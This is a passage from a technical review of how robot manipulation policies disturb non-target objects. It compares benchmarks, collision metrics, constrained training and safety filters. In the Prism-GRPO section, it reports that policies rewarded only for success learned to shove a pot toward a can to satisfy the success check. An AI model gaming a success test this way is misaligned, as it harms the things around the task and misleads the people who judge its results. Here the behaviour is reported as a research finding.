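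However, about two thirds of successes were clean whether or not the policy had seen obstacles in training. Cluttered demonstrations mainly helped the robot complete the task, and the number of clean successes rose roughly in proportion. The version trained without obstacles may have succeeded mostly in easier scenes, where little was in its way, so its share of clean successes could make it look more careful than it was. The collision rate for each version would help settle this, but Li and colleagues don't report it for this experiment.

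A smaller test on a real robot gave similar results. Rasouli and colleagues trained π0 with 42 demonstrations per skill on tables that held only the task's objects, then added 45 per skill with other objects present. Over 216 test scenes, clean success rose from 33% to 48% and the collision rate fell from 38% to 27%. The share of successes that were clean rose only from 70% to 74%. The second version had about twice as many demonstrations, so some of the improvement may come from the extra data rather than from the clutter.

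VLA-Arena tests whether a policy avoids obstacles without having been trained to. The benchmark has 170 tasks, each with three levels of difficulty, and developers may train only on the easiest level. In its suite on static obstacles, the easiest level has a clear workspace, and the harder levels add one or two fragile objects. Zhang and colleagues tested six VLA policies. Five of them succeeded in at least 60% of episodes without obstacles, but none succeeded in more than 32% with two obstacles.

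Zhang and colleagues measured safety by a cumulative cost, which was zero in the clear workspace. Depending on the policy, it averaged between 8 and 56 with one obstacle and between about 3 and 61 with two. For two policies, the cost fell when the second obstacle was added. One of them also succeeded less often, and the other was already failing every time. A policy that gets stuck before it reaches the obstacles adds little to the cost, so a low cost doesn't necessarily mean that the policy avoids them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current policies don't take safety constraints into account. Since the policies had no demonstrations of avoiding obstacles in this suite, it seems safer to conclude only that they don't learn avoidance from practice on an empty table.

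Cui and colleagues took the opposite approach in LIBERO-Safety and trained policies only on collision-free demonstrations. People marked a few key positions for each task, such as where to grasp the object and where to release it, and a motion planner connected them with a collision-free path. People then screened the results, leaving 19,664 demonstrations. These varied in the planner's route, scene layout, lighting, camera position and the robot's starting pose.

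On the easiest level of the tabletop suite, with familiar obstacles that stay still, collisions ended 2.7% of π0.5's episodes. Changing the objects' layout raised this to 6.3%, the largest increase from any change Cui and colleagues tried. Unseen objects raised it to 3.3%, and changes in the camera's viewpoint or the robot's starting pose raised it to 4.7%. If these tests followed the benchmark's usual protocol of five tasks, ten trials and three training seeds, 2.7% corresponds to four collisions and 6.3% to nine or ten, so chance could explain much of the difference.

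In Cui and colleagues' example, π0.5 moved straight to the target when the obstacles were removed. A policy that had merely memorized detours would have kept making them on an empty table, so the result suggests that π0.5 was responding to visible obstacles.

In about 39% of the tabletop episodes, the policy avoided collisions but still failed the task. Some robots hesitated or swung back and forth until time ran out, some moved their arms into positions from which they couldn't continue, and others picked up the wrong object. Picking up the wrong object counts toward the collision rate only if that object is on the task's list of constraints.

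### Why the rates are not comparable

Published collision rates for π0.5 range from 2.7% on LIBERO-Safety's tabletop tasks to 32% in RoboPRO's cluttered scenes. On SafeLIBERO, a benchmark from *VLSA* (2025), the same policy collided in 81% to 83% of episodes when it ran without a safety filter. It would be a mistake to infer from this that one group of researchers built a far more careful robot. Besides using different counting rules, the benchmarks differ in where the obstacles are and in what the policies learned beforehand:

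| Benchmark | Obstacles in the test | Training for the test | Safety measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Distracted Robot* | 1–12 in random places | General robot data | Share of episodes with any contact |
| RoboPRO | 6–15 in the demonstrated path | Half of demonstrations avoid obstacles | Share of episodes with enough movement or force |
| LIBERO-Safety, tabletop | Static, moving or unfamiliar objects | All demonstrations avoid collisions | Share of episodes that a collision ends |
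| VLA-Arena, static obstacles | 0–2 fragile objects | Clear workspace only | Cumulative cost |

VLA-Arena reports an average cost, which can't be converted into a share of episodes. If each step of contact adds to the cost, as the size of the figures suggests, a robot that leans on one bottle for a long time could score worse than one that knocks over three with brief contact.

Some benchmarks combine disturbance with other problems. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) counts disturbed bystander objects together with excessive contact, unstable handling of a held object and contact between parts of the robot. Among 15 tabletop policies with success rates above 90%, between 18% and 28% of episodes were unsafe by this standard. The combined rate doesn't distinguish a policy that knocks over cups from one that grips too hard.

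Even within one benchmark, a policy's collision rate depends on its training data. In LIBERO-Safety, π0.5 collided in 60% of episodes after training without obstacles. After training on collision-free demonstrations among obstacles, it collided in 2.7% of episodes on the tabletop and 10% in a harder suite with unfamiliar objects in simulated human hands. Cui and colleagues don't specify which suites the 60% covers, so the exact size of the improvement is unknown, but the gap is probably too large for the choice of suite to explain.

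## Rearrangement and household chores

A robot that tidies a room or cooks a meal handles many objects over several minutes, and the set of objects it may move changes as it works. A plate on the dining table is a target until the robot has put it in the cabinet. After that, knocking it over while reaching in with the next plate is a disturbance. A policy therefore has to track what it has already done as well as what is in its way.

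### Putting a room back in order

*Visual Room Rearrangement* (Weihs, Deitke and colleagues, 2021), an early benchmark for rearrangement tasks, did take points off for moving the wrong things. It uses AI2-THOR, the collection of virtual rooms to which Ehsani and colleagues added a robot arm. A simulated agent first walks around a tidy room. The researchers then remove the agent, move or open as many as five objects, and return the agent, which has to restore the room from memory. In an easier version, the agent sees the tidy and shuffled rooms side by side at every step.

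Let $M_{\text{start}}$ be the set of objects that are out of place when the agent starts tidying, and $M_{\text{end}}$ the set that are out of place when it finishes. One of the scores, called fixed-strict, is:

$$\text{FixedStrict} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } M_{\text{end}} \setminus M_{\text{start}} \neq \emptyset \\[4pt] 1 - \dfrac{|M_{\text{end}}|}{|M_{\text{start}}|} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

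An agent that restores three of four misplaced objects scores 75%, but it scores zero if it also moves a correctly placed mug to another shelf.

The rule is lenient about small movements. An object counts as in place if its bounding box overlaps enough with the box at the correct position, meaning that the volume they share is at least half the volume they cover together. For a box that slides sideways by a fraction $x$ of its width, this gives:

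$$\frac{1-x}{1+x} \geq 0.5 \;\Rightarrow\; x \leq \tfrac{1}{3}$$

A laptop 36 cm wide could slide 12 cm along a desk and still count as in place, whereas Ni and colleagues allow a total of 1 cm of movement across all objects. But a broken object never counts as in place, so an agent that breaks a glass scores zero even if the glass hasn't moved.

The agent has few opportunities to break anything, though, because it has no physical arm. It picks up an object by naming its type, and the action fails if it would make the object hit something. If the agent lets go of an object while the correct place is in view and within 1.5 m, the simulator puts the object exactly there. The score therefore mostly penalizes an agent for carrying off the wrong object, and barely measures clumsy movement.

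Weihs and colleagues define four measures, none of which gives the share of episodes in which the agent misplaced something new. The closest is the "energy" remaining, which compares how far all objects are from their correct states before and after tidying. An agent that does nothing scores 1. In unfamiliar rooms, the agents that learned to tidy by imitation averaged between 1.04 and 1.12, so they left the rooms slightly worse than they found them. Some of this increase may come from moving misplaced objects further from their correct states, rather than from disturbing objects that were already in place. Agents trained only by reinforcement learning averaged 0.98 to 0.99, mainly because they hardly moved anything.

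Trabucco, Sigurdsson and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach for Visual Rearrangement*, raised the fixed-strict score on the harder version from 1.9%, the best earlier result in their comparison, to 16.6%. Their agent builds a 3D map of the tidy room and another of the shuffled room, then moves every object whose position differs by more than 5 cm. If the agent fails to recognize a vase properly in one map, the vase may appear to have moved, and the agent may move it out of its correct place.

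Recognition errors were the main obstacle. When Trabucco and colleagues gave the software perfect labels for everything in its images, the fixed-strict score rose to 59.3%. Accepting only confident detections and exploring less each reduced the number of newly misplaced objects. Less exploration helped because an agent that sees fewer objects makes fewer mistakes about them.

*SplatR* (P S, Melnik and Nandi, 2024) lists another measure for several methods, the number of misplaced objects at the end of an episode divided by the number at the start. For Trabucco and colleagues' method it is 1.02, which means that on average the method newly misplaced slightly more objects than it restored. Its fixed-strict score was still almost nine times the previous best, because that score can't fall below zero, however many objects the agent moves by mistake.

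SplatR itself lowered the ratio to 0.62. It renders the tidy room from the agent's current viewpoint and compares that image with the camera's view. It restored 38.9% of the objects, which implies that it newly misplaced only about 0.01 objects for each one originally out of place. But P S and colleagues tested it on only 26 episodes, and their figures are consistent with the agent moving something it shouldn't have in just one of them.

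### Expert review of 500 recordings

The simulated robot in the BEHAVIOR-1K challenge has two arms with grippers on a wheeled base, so it can drop, tip and hit things. The 2025 challenge consisted of 50 chores, such as packing a lunchbox or clearing a table. According to *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), the winning team's report, the robot attempted each chore ten times from randomized starting positions, with a time limit of twice the average time people had needed. Human demonstrations averaged between six and seven minutes.

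Rasouli and colleagues re-examined the challenge in *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, the paper that introduced the sQ and seQ scores. Eight robotics experts divided up 500 recordings of the winning policy, ten for each chore, and noted what caused errors in each sub-goal. The researchers sorted the causes into ten categories, including failed grasps, collisions, poor handling of objects and doing steps in the wrong order.

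Failed grasps were the most common cause, occurring in more chores than any other. Many involved books and other flat objects, which the robot has to slide to the edge of a table before it can get its fingers underneath. The robot also often misjudged how far away things were.

Rasouli and colleagues also found that the robot almost always hit something other than the object it was handling, such as furniture or a container. This is surprising because the scenes were mostly uncluttered and most of the objects were part of the chore. The robot might hit the table it had to put the plates on, or the coffee machine it had to insert a filter into. In *Distracted Robot* and RoboPRO, by contrast, researchers had added objects to get in the way.

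The policy also mixed up chores. In one recording it put a chicken on a shoe rack, and in another it put a shoe in the fridge. Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, the team's report on its next entry, that the 2025 policy received a learned code for each chore instead of text, so it can't have misread a written instruction. The code identifies the chore, but the policy has to learn from demonstrations which objects matter at each stage.

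The review gives only a rough idea of how often the robot hit things. The main ranking counts each type of error once per chore, so a chore with one collision in ten attempts counts the same as one with a collision in every attempt. By total occurrences, collisions were less common than steps done in the wrong order. The experts were also looking for causes of errors in sub-goals, so they may have left out collisions that didn't prevent the robot from reaching a sub-goal.

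Rasouli and colleagues write that safety violations are rare in the training data, so careless demonstrations are unlikely to explain these accidents. However, a chore that lasts several minutes gives the errors of behaviour cloning more time to compound.

### Safety violations in 20 chores

To measure the damage, Rasouli and colleagues reran the winning policy and the runner-up, Comet, on 20 of the 50 chores. They chose chores of moderate difficulty that require supporting objects, such as a chopping board. They left out chores without such objects, like cooking a hot dog, and very long ones, like making a pizza.

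The winner's average seQ, 0.356, was higher than its Q-score of 0.256 because a policy gets credit for supporting objects that it leaves alone. If all $M$ of them stay unharmed in a chore with $N$ ordinary sub-goals, this credit raises the score above sQ by:

$$\text{seQ-Oracle} - sQ = \frac{M}{N+M}\,(1 - sQ)$$

Policies that achieve less gain more from the credit for leaving supporting objects unharmed. When cooking a cabbage, the winning policy met none of the ordinary sub-goals, but it would have scored 0.556 if it had harmed no supporting objects.

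Over the 20 chores, the winner's upper value averaged 0.395, which is 0.039 above its average seQ. Disturbance probably lowered the score by slightly less than this, because in five chores seQ is below the upper value even though Rasouli and colleagues report no violations against non-target objects. Under their definitions, the two scores should be equal in those chores, which account for about a seventh of the difference.

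Violation counts are easier to interpret than the scores. The winner averaged 0.53 violations per attempt involving target objects and 0.35 involving non-target objects. If each average covers the usual ten attempts per chore, the totals are about 107 and 69 violations in 200 attempts.

Violations against target objects occurred in 17 of the 20 chores. When the robot had to bring bottles of water, for example, it averaged 1.2 such violations (holding a bottle sideways counts as one), and subtracting credit for them lowered its score from 0.233 to 0.133. In most chores the score didn't change, because the robot failed the affected sub-goals anyway. While collecting toys, it averaged 1.1 violations and its score stayed at 0.583. Comet averaged 4.8 violations while cooking bacon, and its score didn't change either.

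Violations against non-target objects were more concentrated. They occurred in only eight chores, and the four in this table account for more than three quarters of them. The number of supporting objects isn't stated directly, but it follows from the published scores:

| Chore | Q-score | Supporting objects | Non-target violations per attempt | seQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting vegetables | 0.469 | 3 | 1.9 | 0.450 |
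| Cooking a cabbage | 0.000 | 5 | 1.5 | 0.389 |
| Canning food | 0.030 | 3 | 1.2 | 0.162 |
| Chopping an onion | 0.325 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.563 |

Sorting vegetables was one of the robot's more successful chores, but the robot still dropped, endangered or displaced nearly two of the three supporting objects in an average attempt. Someone who saw only the Q-score of 0.469 would conclude that the robot had sorted about half of the vegetables, and would not know that it had disturbed the objects around them.

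The cabbage chore is the clearest case of harm without benefit, because the robot achieved nothing and still averaged 1.5 violations against the five supporting objects, such as dropping the chopping board on the floor. The robot's seQ on this chore, 0.389, was still higher than its average across all 20 chores because the other supporting objects stayed in place.

Neither policy committed any violations while putting away decorations, but that doesn't necessarily mean the robot was careful. Rasouli and colleagues explain that it only had to put a cauldron next to a coffee table, so it never touched the table, the only non-target object it could have disturbed.

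They also argue that low success kept the number of violations down, because a robot that can't grasp an object or reach the right place has little chance to disturb anything later in the chore. This is surely true of some chores, such as freezing pies, where the winner scored 0.057 and disturbed no supporting object. But the cabbage and canning results show that a robot can score almost nothing and still do plenty of damage. A low Q-score means that the robot met few goal conditions, and it may have spent several minutes handling knives and boards without meeting any.

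Like seQ, the violation counts leave out every object that the chore's description doesn't mention. The experts recorded collisions with walls and furniture, but only as causes of failure. Nobody has published how far everything else in these houses moved. Because Rasouli and colleagues picked chores that involve supporting objects, the average of 0.35 may also be too high for the benchmark as a whole.

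The figures for individual chores are also imprecise. When Rasouli and colleagues reran the winning policy with its published settings, its scores differed from the official ones in most chores, and by more than 27% in three. They suspect that the simulator introduces small random changes in lighting and shadows, to which the policy is sensitive. With ten attempts per chore, an average of 0.1 violations means a single accident, which might not happen in another run.

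### The 2026 challenge

Policies have since improved a great deal. The 2026 challenge had 100 chores and a shorter time limit of one and a half times the average human time. He, Ye and colleagues (2026) report in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* that their second-placed policy had a Q-score of 0.615 and fully completed 41.2% of attempts. The 2025 winner scored 0.260 on that year's private test. The new policy builds on a world action model, which learns to predict future camera images together with the robot's movements.

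The official score still counts only goal conditions. He and colleagues cite the re-examination, but they evaluate their own policy by partial and full completion. A policy that gets much further into each chore will handle more objects and have more chances to knock something over, so the 2025 violation counts can't be used to predict whether it would commit more or fewer violations.

Larchenko and colleagues came ninth in 2026 with an improved version of their winning policy. On 14 chores where the policy did badly, they instead let GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's large language model, control the robot by writing short programs. It averaged 0.639 on these chores, compared with 0.108 for the policy. The language model received no contact or force signals, so it had to infer from camera images and the positions of the robot's fingers whether a grasp was holding. It might therefore not have detected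 the robot bumping an object hidden from the cameras.

Their report also contains some indirect evidence of disturbance. To save time, Larchenko and colleagues ran many attempts in the same simulator without restarting it, and found that they had to restore the whole scene each time. Otherwise, appliances and furniture unrelated to the chore could still be open or out of place in the next attempt.

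They ran about 9,000 attempts during the competition. For the attempts they recorded, they saved the state of every object loaded in the scene, including those that play no part in the chore, at the start, every 30 steps and at the end. A researcher could use these files to calculate total displacement, the measure Ni and colleagues used in their kitchens, for every object in the house.

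## Training and filtering policies to avoid other objects

Behaviour cloning gives a collision no more weight than any other error. Researchers have tried to address this in VLA policies either by training the policy further with an explicit penalty for collisions or by correcting its actions while the robot moves.

### A budget for collisions

With an explicit cost, training uses two numbers at each step, a reward $r_t$ for the task and a cost $c_t$ for unsafe behaviour. The cost might be 1 whenever the arm touches a bottle and 0 otherwise. The policy $\pi$ should then solve:

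$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \leq d$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $d$ is the budget, the maximum average cost per episode. Because the limit applies to the average, a policy can meet it even if it knocks everything off the table in a few episodes, as long as it disturbs little in the rest.

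As in PPO-Lagrangian, the training algorithm scales the cost by a multiplier $\eta$ and subtracts it from the reward. It adjusts $\eta$ according to the average cost $\bar{c}$ of the latest attempts:

$$\eta \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \eta + \alpha(\bar{c} - d)\big)$$

With a positive budget, unlike the budget of zero in the kitchen experiments, the multiplier can also fall.

*SafeDojo* (2026) sets $d$ to 0.2 and the step size $\alpha$ to 0.05. If the average cost is 0.5, the multiplier rises by 0.015 per update. Training lasts only 20 to 100 updates, and 20 updates at that cost would raise the multiplier by 0.3, so its starting value matters a great deal. On one task, a starting value of 0.2 led to 74% success and 58% clean success. Starting at 0.1 led to 46% success and 38% clean success, and starting at 0.6 led to 36% and 26%. The highest starting value thus had the lowest clean success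 rate. Similarly, in the kitchen experiments, a penalty from the start kept the robot from learning its task.

### SafeVLA and ShieldVLA

SafeVLA (Borong Zhang et al., 2025) applies this kind of training to VLA policies. It again uses PPO-Lagrangian, but starts from a pretrained policy that can already do part of the task. This resembles the two-stage training that worked in the kitchens.

Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, compared SafeVLA with their own method in five simulated environments. Three of these involve only driving. In the other two, a mobile robot fetches an object in a house, and a fixed arm reaches past an upright cylinder on a table:

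| Training | Fetching: clean success | Fetching: cost per episode | Reaching: clean success | Reaching: cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 15% | 14.1 | 10% | 45.0 |
| SafeVLA | 34% | 8.98 | 34% | 13.4 |
| ShieldVLA | 49% | 5.50 | 45% | 3.50 |

SafeVLA more than doubled clean success on the fetching task and cut the safety cost by 36%. That cost covers five categories of hazard for indoor robots: corners, blind spots, dangerous equipment, fragile objects and critical situations. Only the fragile objects category is clearly about the things around the task, and the published comparison gives only the total. A robot could therefore lower its cost by getting wedged into corners less often, without disturbing fewer objects.

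ShieldVLA replaces the constant trade-off between reward and cost with a switch. A network estimates how safe the robot can stay from its current state $s$:

$$V(s) = \max_\pi \min_{t \geq 0} \gamma^t\, \ell(s_t)$$

The margin $\ell$ is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, and $V(s)$ is the lowest margin the robot will reach from state $s$ if it acts as safely as possible. When the corresponding estimate for the robot's intended action is above a threshold, training uses only the task reward. Otherwise, training drops the task reward and pushes the policy towards safer actions. In theory, this keeps the robot from being overly cautious when nothing is nearby.

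The margin comes from a vision-language model that scores each training image on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is. Tayal and Nambi calibrate these scores against a single label per episode, which records whether anything unsafe happened. The finished policy runs without the vision-language model.

ShieldVLA reportedly lowers cost by 57% on average compared with SafeVLA and raises success by 0.13. The reported results support the 0.13 gain but not the 57% reduction. Averaging the five percentage reductions gives 47%, and comparing the summed costs gives 55%. The reduction was 39% for fetching and 74% for reaching. Success also requires an episode with no violations, so the gain could come from completing more tasks, completing them more safely, or both.

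They also replaced the graded image scores with a binary collision signal. On the reaching task, clean success fell from 45% to 25%, although the cost also fell. On the fetching task, which involves actual manipulation, clean success rose from 49% to 60%, while the cost rose from 5.50 to 7.14. Graded scores therefore don't always increase clean success.

### Practising collisions in generated video

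A policy can learn from collisions only if some occur, and collisions with real objects such as bottles could break them. *SafeDojo* trains the policy inside a video model, a network that predicts what the camera would show after each action. The model generates eight frames at a time, and another network uses them to estimate whether the task is succeeding. A separate network predicts the probability of touching an obstacle at each step from the video model's internal state and the policy's proposed actions.

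An attempt's cost is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities. Averaging over the whole attempt would make a brief collision almost disappear among hundreds of harmless steps. The policy makes 16 attempts from the same starting image, and the software expresses each attempt's reward and cost relative to the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu_r}{\sigma_r} - \eta\,\frac{c_i - \mu_c}{\sigma_c}$$

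Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the group's mean and standard deviation. Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if $A_i$ is positive. With $\eta = 0.2$, an attempt one standard deviation above average in both reward and cost has $A_i = 0.8$, so training still reinforces it despite the likely collision.

The tests used SafeLIBERO, the benchmark from *VLSA*. It adds everyday objects as obstacles to 16 tabletop tasks from LIBERO, an older benchmark in which the arm rarely has anything in its way. Each task has one version with obstacles near the target (Level I) and another with obstacles in the arm's path (Level II). Each version has 50 random arrangements, for a total of 1,600 episodes.

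All the policies in this table started from the same VLA policy, OpenVLA-OFT, after it had learned from collision-free demonstrations. The results are for Level I:

| Further training | Success rate | Clean success rate | Clean share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1% | 39.0% | 75% |
| PPO, reward for success only | 54.1% | 39.9% | 74% |
| Video model, reward for success only (WMPO) | 60.6% | 44.9% | 74% |
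| SafeVLA | 54.3% | 45.0% | 83% |
| SafeDojo | 64.5% | 53.3% | 83% |

This comparison measures collisions with obstacles separately from SafeVLA's other hazards, and it is the best evidence here that cost limits work. Training for success alone barely changed the share of successes that were clean, even when the robot completed more tasks. Both methods with a cost limit raised that share by about eight percentage points without lowering average success. SafeDojo had more clean successes than SafeVLA because it completed more tasks, since the same share of each method's successes was clean.

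The gains didn't extend to the suite of longer tasks. SafeDojo's clean success rate there was 34%, the same as before the extra training, and SafeVLA's was 31%. On Level II, which none of these policies had trained on, SafeDojo led SafeVLA by 49.62% to 49.50%, a difference of one episode in 800.

SafeDojo's training finished with an average predicted cost of 0.101, within the budget of 0.2. That cost was predicted for generated video, and the paper notes that it doesn't show that the robot stays within the budget when deployed. The contact predictor gave a step with contact a higher probability than a step without it about 91% to 97% of the time. It learned from yes-or-no labels, so it can't distinguish a brush from a hard blow.

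### Judging from images what the robot disturbed

In *Prism-GRPO*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) reward clean attempts without setting a budget. They normally get information about contact from a simulator, but also tested whether a vision-language model could supply it from images.

The model receives eight frames from an attempt, in order, and a prompt that names the target, whose movement it should ignore. It has to compare the position of every other object in the first and last frames and look for brief contacts in the frames between. It then answers whether the robot collided with anything other than the target, including the table and the wall. A light touch counts as a collision if it moves something.

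The answer becomes a quality score $q$, which is 1 for a clean attempt and 0 for one with a collision. The reward is:

$$R = \text{success} + 0.2\,q$$

The reward is 1.2 for a clean success, 1 for a success with a collision, 0.2 for a clean failure and 0 for a failure with a collision. If every real attempt at the task causes a collision, stopping early gives a higher expected reward only when the robot would succeed less than 20% of the time. In the kitchen experiments, which used a larger penalty, the threshold was about 45%.

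The policy makes eight attempts at the same scene, and training reinforces each according to how far its reward exceeds the average of the other seven. Suppose all eight succeed, but three knock something over. If only success counted, all eight would score the same, and the usual method would discard the group. With the quality score, each clean attempt scores 0.086 above the average of the other seven, and each attempt with a collision scores 0.143 below it. The policy can therefore learn to avoid collisions even in scenes where it always succeeds.

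The judge misses many collisions. Among 256 attempts, it correctly labelled 142 of the 148 clean ones but only 60 of the 108 with contact. This reduces the average difference in reward between clean and contact attempts from 0.2 to about 0.1, which still favours the clean ones. A bigger worry is that training may mostly discourage collisions that are easy to see, because a quick knock that leaves everything roughly where it was can easily fall between the eight frames.

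Deng and colleagues tested the judge on one task, in which two arms lift a pot. The policy needed at least 38% fewer attempts to match a policy trained on success alone, and made less contact with other objects. The two versions that used the simulator's contact data did even better.

They also found that ordinary training could teach a policy to disturb an object as a way of completing the task. The task was to put a can beside a pot, and the success test checked only where the two ended up, so some policies learned to shove the pot towards the can. After training on success alone, between 0.7% and 7.0% of successful episodes moved the pot by at least 10 cm, depending on the random seed. After training with the quality score, which here was based on the simulator's contact data, the range was 0.6% to 1.3%.

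### Correcting actions at run time

These methods all change the policy, which takes a lot of computation and has to be repeated for each new policy. A safety filter does not change the policy. AEGIS, the filter in *VLSA*, processes each action the policy outputs before it reaches the robot.

The filter first locates the obstacle. A vision-language model receives the instruction and a camera image, and names the object most likely to get in the robot's way. An object detector then draws a box around that object in the image. The software uses depth data from two viewpoints to convert the contents of the box into a cloud of 3D points. It discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre, keeps the largest remaining cluster and fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses it. A second ellipsoid, of fixed size, represents the gripper.

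Let $h$ be the distance between the two ellipsoids. The filter looks for the action $u$ closest to the policy's own action $u_{\text{vla}}$ that satisfies a limit on how fast this distance may shrink:

$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_u \lVert u - u_{\text{vla}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{h} \geq -10\,h$$

Engineers call $h$ a control barrier function. The constraint limits how quickly the gap can close, and the limit tightens as the gap narrows. When $h$ reaches zero, the constraint prevents the gap from shrinking further.

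Suppose that the gripper moves straight towards a bottle at $v$ metres per second. The gap then shrinks at the same speed, so $\dot{h} = -v$, and the constraint becomes $v \leq 10h$. The closest permitted speed is:

$$v_{\text{safe}} = \min(v_{\text{vla}},\; 10h)$$

When the gap is 5 cm, the speed limit is 0.5 m/s, so the filter doesn't change a commanded speed of 0.2 m/s. At 1 cm, the limit is 0.1 m/s, so the filter halves the commanded speed. AEGIS runs 20 times per second, so a gripper moving at the limit covers half the remaining gap in each step. The gap shrinks from 1 cm to 5 mm, then to 2.5 mm, and never reaches zero.

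In three dimensions, the filter restricts only movement towards the obstacle. If the hand is 1 cm from the bottle and the policy commands 0.2 m/s towards it and 0.1 m/s sideways, the filter reduces the speed towards the bottle to 0.1 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged, so the hand can slide past. But if the policy heads straight for the bottle, the filter may stop the hand, and getting around the bottle then depends on what the policy does next.

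### Results with and without the filter

On SafeLIBERO, AEGIS made a large difference to π0.5. The table shows the results when the policy could both move and turn the gripper:

| | Collision rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 82.9% | 57.8% |
| π0.5 with AEGIS | 31.1% | 67.5% |

When the policy could only move the gripper without turning it, collisions fell from 81.3% to 22.1% and success rose from 50.9% to 68.1%. *VLSA* attributes the higher success to avoiding collisions, such as those that would have made obstacles fall and hide the target. The suite of longer tasks was again the exception. With turning allowed, its success rate fell from 54.3% to 46.3%, even though the robot avoided far more collisions.

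The filter at least doubled clean success, from at most 17.1% to at least 36.4%. These bounds follow from the two rates in the table, because the paper doesn't report clean success itself.

*SafeDojo* reports the opposite for the same filter on the same benchmark. Adding AEGIS to the OpenVLA-OFT policy lowered its success rate on Level I from 52.1% to 32.4%, and its clean success rate from 39.0% to 28.5%. The share of successes that were clean rose from 75% to 88%. This policy had already learned from collision-free demonstrations, so the filter had fewer collisions to prevent and more opportunities to interfere with harmless movements. Differences in how the two groups set up the filter may also have contributed.

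### Does the filter make robots overcautious?

The filter intervenes only when the hand gets close to an obstacle, and then changes the action as little as possible. In *VLSA*'s own tests, episodes became slightly shorter with the filter. But even a minimal change to one action can spoil the rest of the movement. *VLSA* acknowledges that the filter can push the arm into positions that the policy rarely encountered in training, such as higher above the table, from which the policy may not recover.

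Zou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Stem*, tested how often this happens. They gave the filter the exact positions of all obstacles, so faulty vision couldn't be the cause of any failure. They used three simulated tasks, each with static and with moving obstacles. These are the averages over the six settings:

| | Clean success | Collision | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 6% | 74% | 20% |
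| π0.5 trained on avoidance demonstrations | 17% | 46% | 37% |
| π0.5 with barrier filter on the gripper | 24% | 29% | 48% |
| π0.5 with barrier filter on gripper and arm | 23% | 26% | 50% |
| π0.5 with VLA-Stem | 53% | 21% | 26% |

The filter prevented most collisions and quadrupled successes without collisions, but in about half of all episodes the robot hit nothing and still failed. Zou and colleagues found that small corrections near the target often ruined the grasp. Large detours took the arm too far from the movements the policy had learned. In scenes with moving obstacles, some episodes were free of collisions only because the robot had stopped performing the task before the obstacle arrived.

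Their alternative, VLA-Stem, replaces the fixed rule with a small learned policy. It treats the VLA policy's next few movements as a suggested path. From this path, the robot's joint readings and the positions and sizes of nearby obstacles, it computes the action that the robot carries out. During training it receives a reward for completing the task, loses a point for each step with a collision, and earns a reward for staying near the suggested path:

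$$r^{\text{follow}} = e^{-k\,d^*}$$

Here $d^*$ is the distance to the nearest part of the path still ahead, and $k$ sets how quickly the reward fades. The robot doesn't have to be at a particular point at a particular time, so it can wait for a moving obstacle to pass and carry on. Instead rewarding the robot for matching the VLA policy step by step reduced average success from 63% to 30% on a task where household objects go into a container.

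Training again introduced obstacles only after the policy had learned to follow the path without them. This method uses a penalty whose weight changes from stage to stage, rather than a budget.

The comparison slightly favors VLA-Stem, which trained for about 82 million simulated steps with a reward for completing these particular tasks, while the barrier filter needs no training. On the container task, VLA-Stem raised success from 61% to 71% even without obstacles, so some of its lead comes from being better at the task. But that 10-point gain is too small to account for its 29-point lead in clean success.

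### Obstacles that the filter misses

AEGIS comes with a proof that the gripper won't hit the obstacle, but the proof assumes that the ellipsoids fully enclose the gripper and the correct object. *VLSA* attributes most of the remaining collisions to failures of this assumption. The vision-language model may identify the wrong object, the detector may misplace it, or the software may discard too many points and make the obstacle look smaller than it is.

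Even with perfect vision, the filter would leave some objects unprotected, because the model selects only one obstacle. If it selects the milk carton, the filter does not protect the wine glass beside it. An engineer could add a constraint for every object on the table, and the computation would probably stay fast, since the single constraint takes less than 2% of each control cycle.

Extra constraints would make the robot more cautious, though. The smallest ellipsoid around a rectangular box is about 1.7 times as wide as the box in each direction, and the gripper's own ellipsoid measures roughly 12 by 24 by 22 cm. When objects are close together, these ellipsoids could rule out routes that the real gripper would fit through. Discarding the outermost points makes the obstacle's ellipsoid smaller and reopens some of these routes, but the guarantee then no longer holds.

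### Held objects and the rest of the arm

The gripper's ellipsoid stays the same size whatever the gripper is holding. If the robot carries a long spatula, the filter keeps the hand clear of a bottle, but the spatula can still knock it over. The filter would therefore not prevent the collision in RoboPRO's example, where a held object knocks over a bottle. The obvious remedy is to measure the object after grasping it and enlarge the ellipsoid, but that leaves the robot less room to move.

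*VLSA* points out that the elbow and forearm aren't covered either. Zou and colleagues added constraints for the parts of the arm most likely to hit something, but the average collision rate fell only from 29% to 26%. The filter had exact obstacle positions, which suggests that faulty vision doesn't explain all the collisions. However, they had tuned the filter for the most clean successes rather than the fewest collisions, so a stricter setting might have prevented more collisions.

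### Tasks that require contact

A filter that forbids contact with obstacles works poorly when the robot has to move one to reach its target. If a tomato is behind a bowl and the vision-language model identifies the bowl as the main obstacle, the filter keeps the hand away from the bowl it needs to move. Giving the model the instruction when it chooses the obstacle helps if the instruction mentions the bowl, as in "put the tomato in the bowl". It helps less if the instruction is only to fetch the tomato, because the model then has to infer that the bowl is in the way and that the robot may move it.

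Training with a budget is more flexible here, since the policy can make one necessary push if the task reward is large enough. The reward in *Prism-GRPO* also ranks a success with a collision above any failure. But neither method distinguishes a necessary push from a careless one of the same kind. ShieldVLA's switch may work less well, because it turns off the task reward whenever the estimated safety is too low, which could well happen when a hand is about to push a bowl.

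## Measuring disturbance on real robots

On a real robot, researchers have to use video, depth images or force readings to work out which objects moved, because nothing records every object's position automatically, as a simulator does. All of these methods miss some disturbances, and many trials record only whether the robot completed its task.

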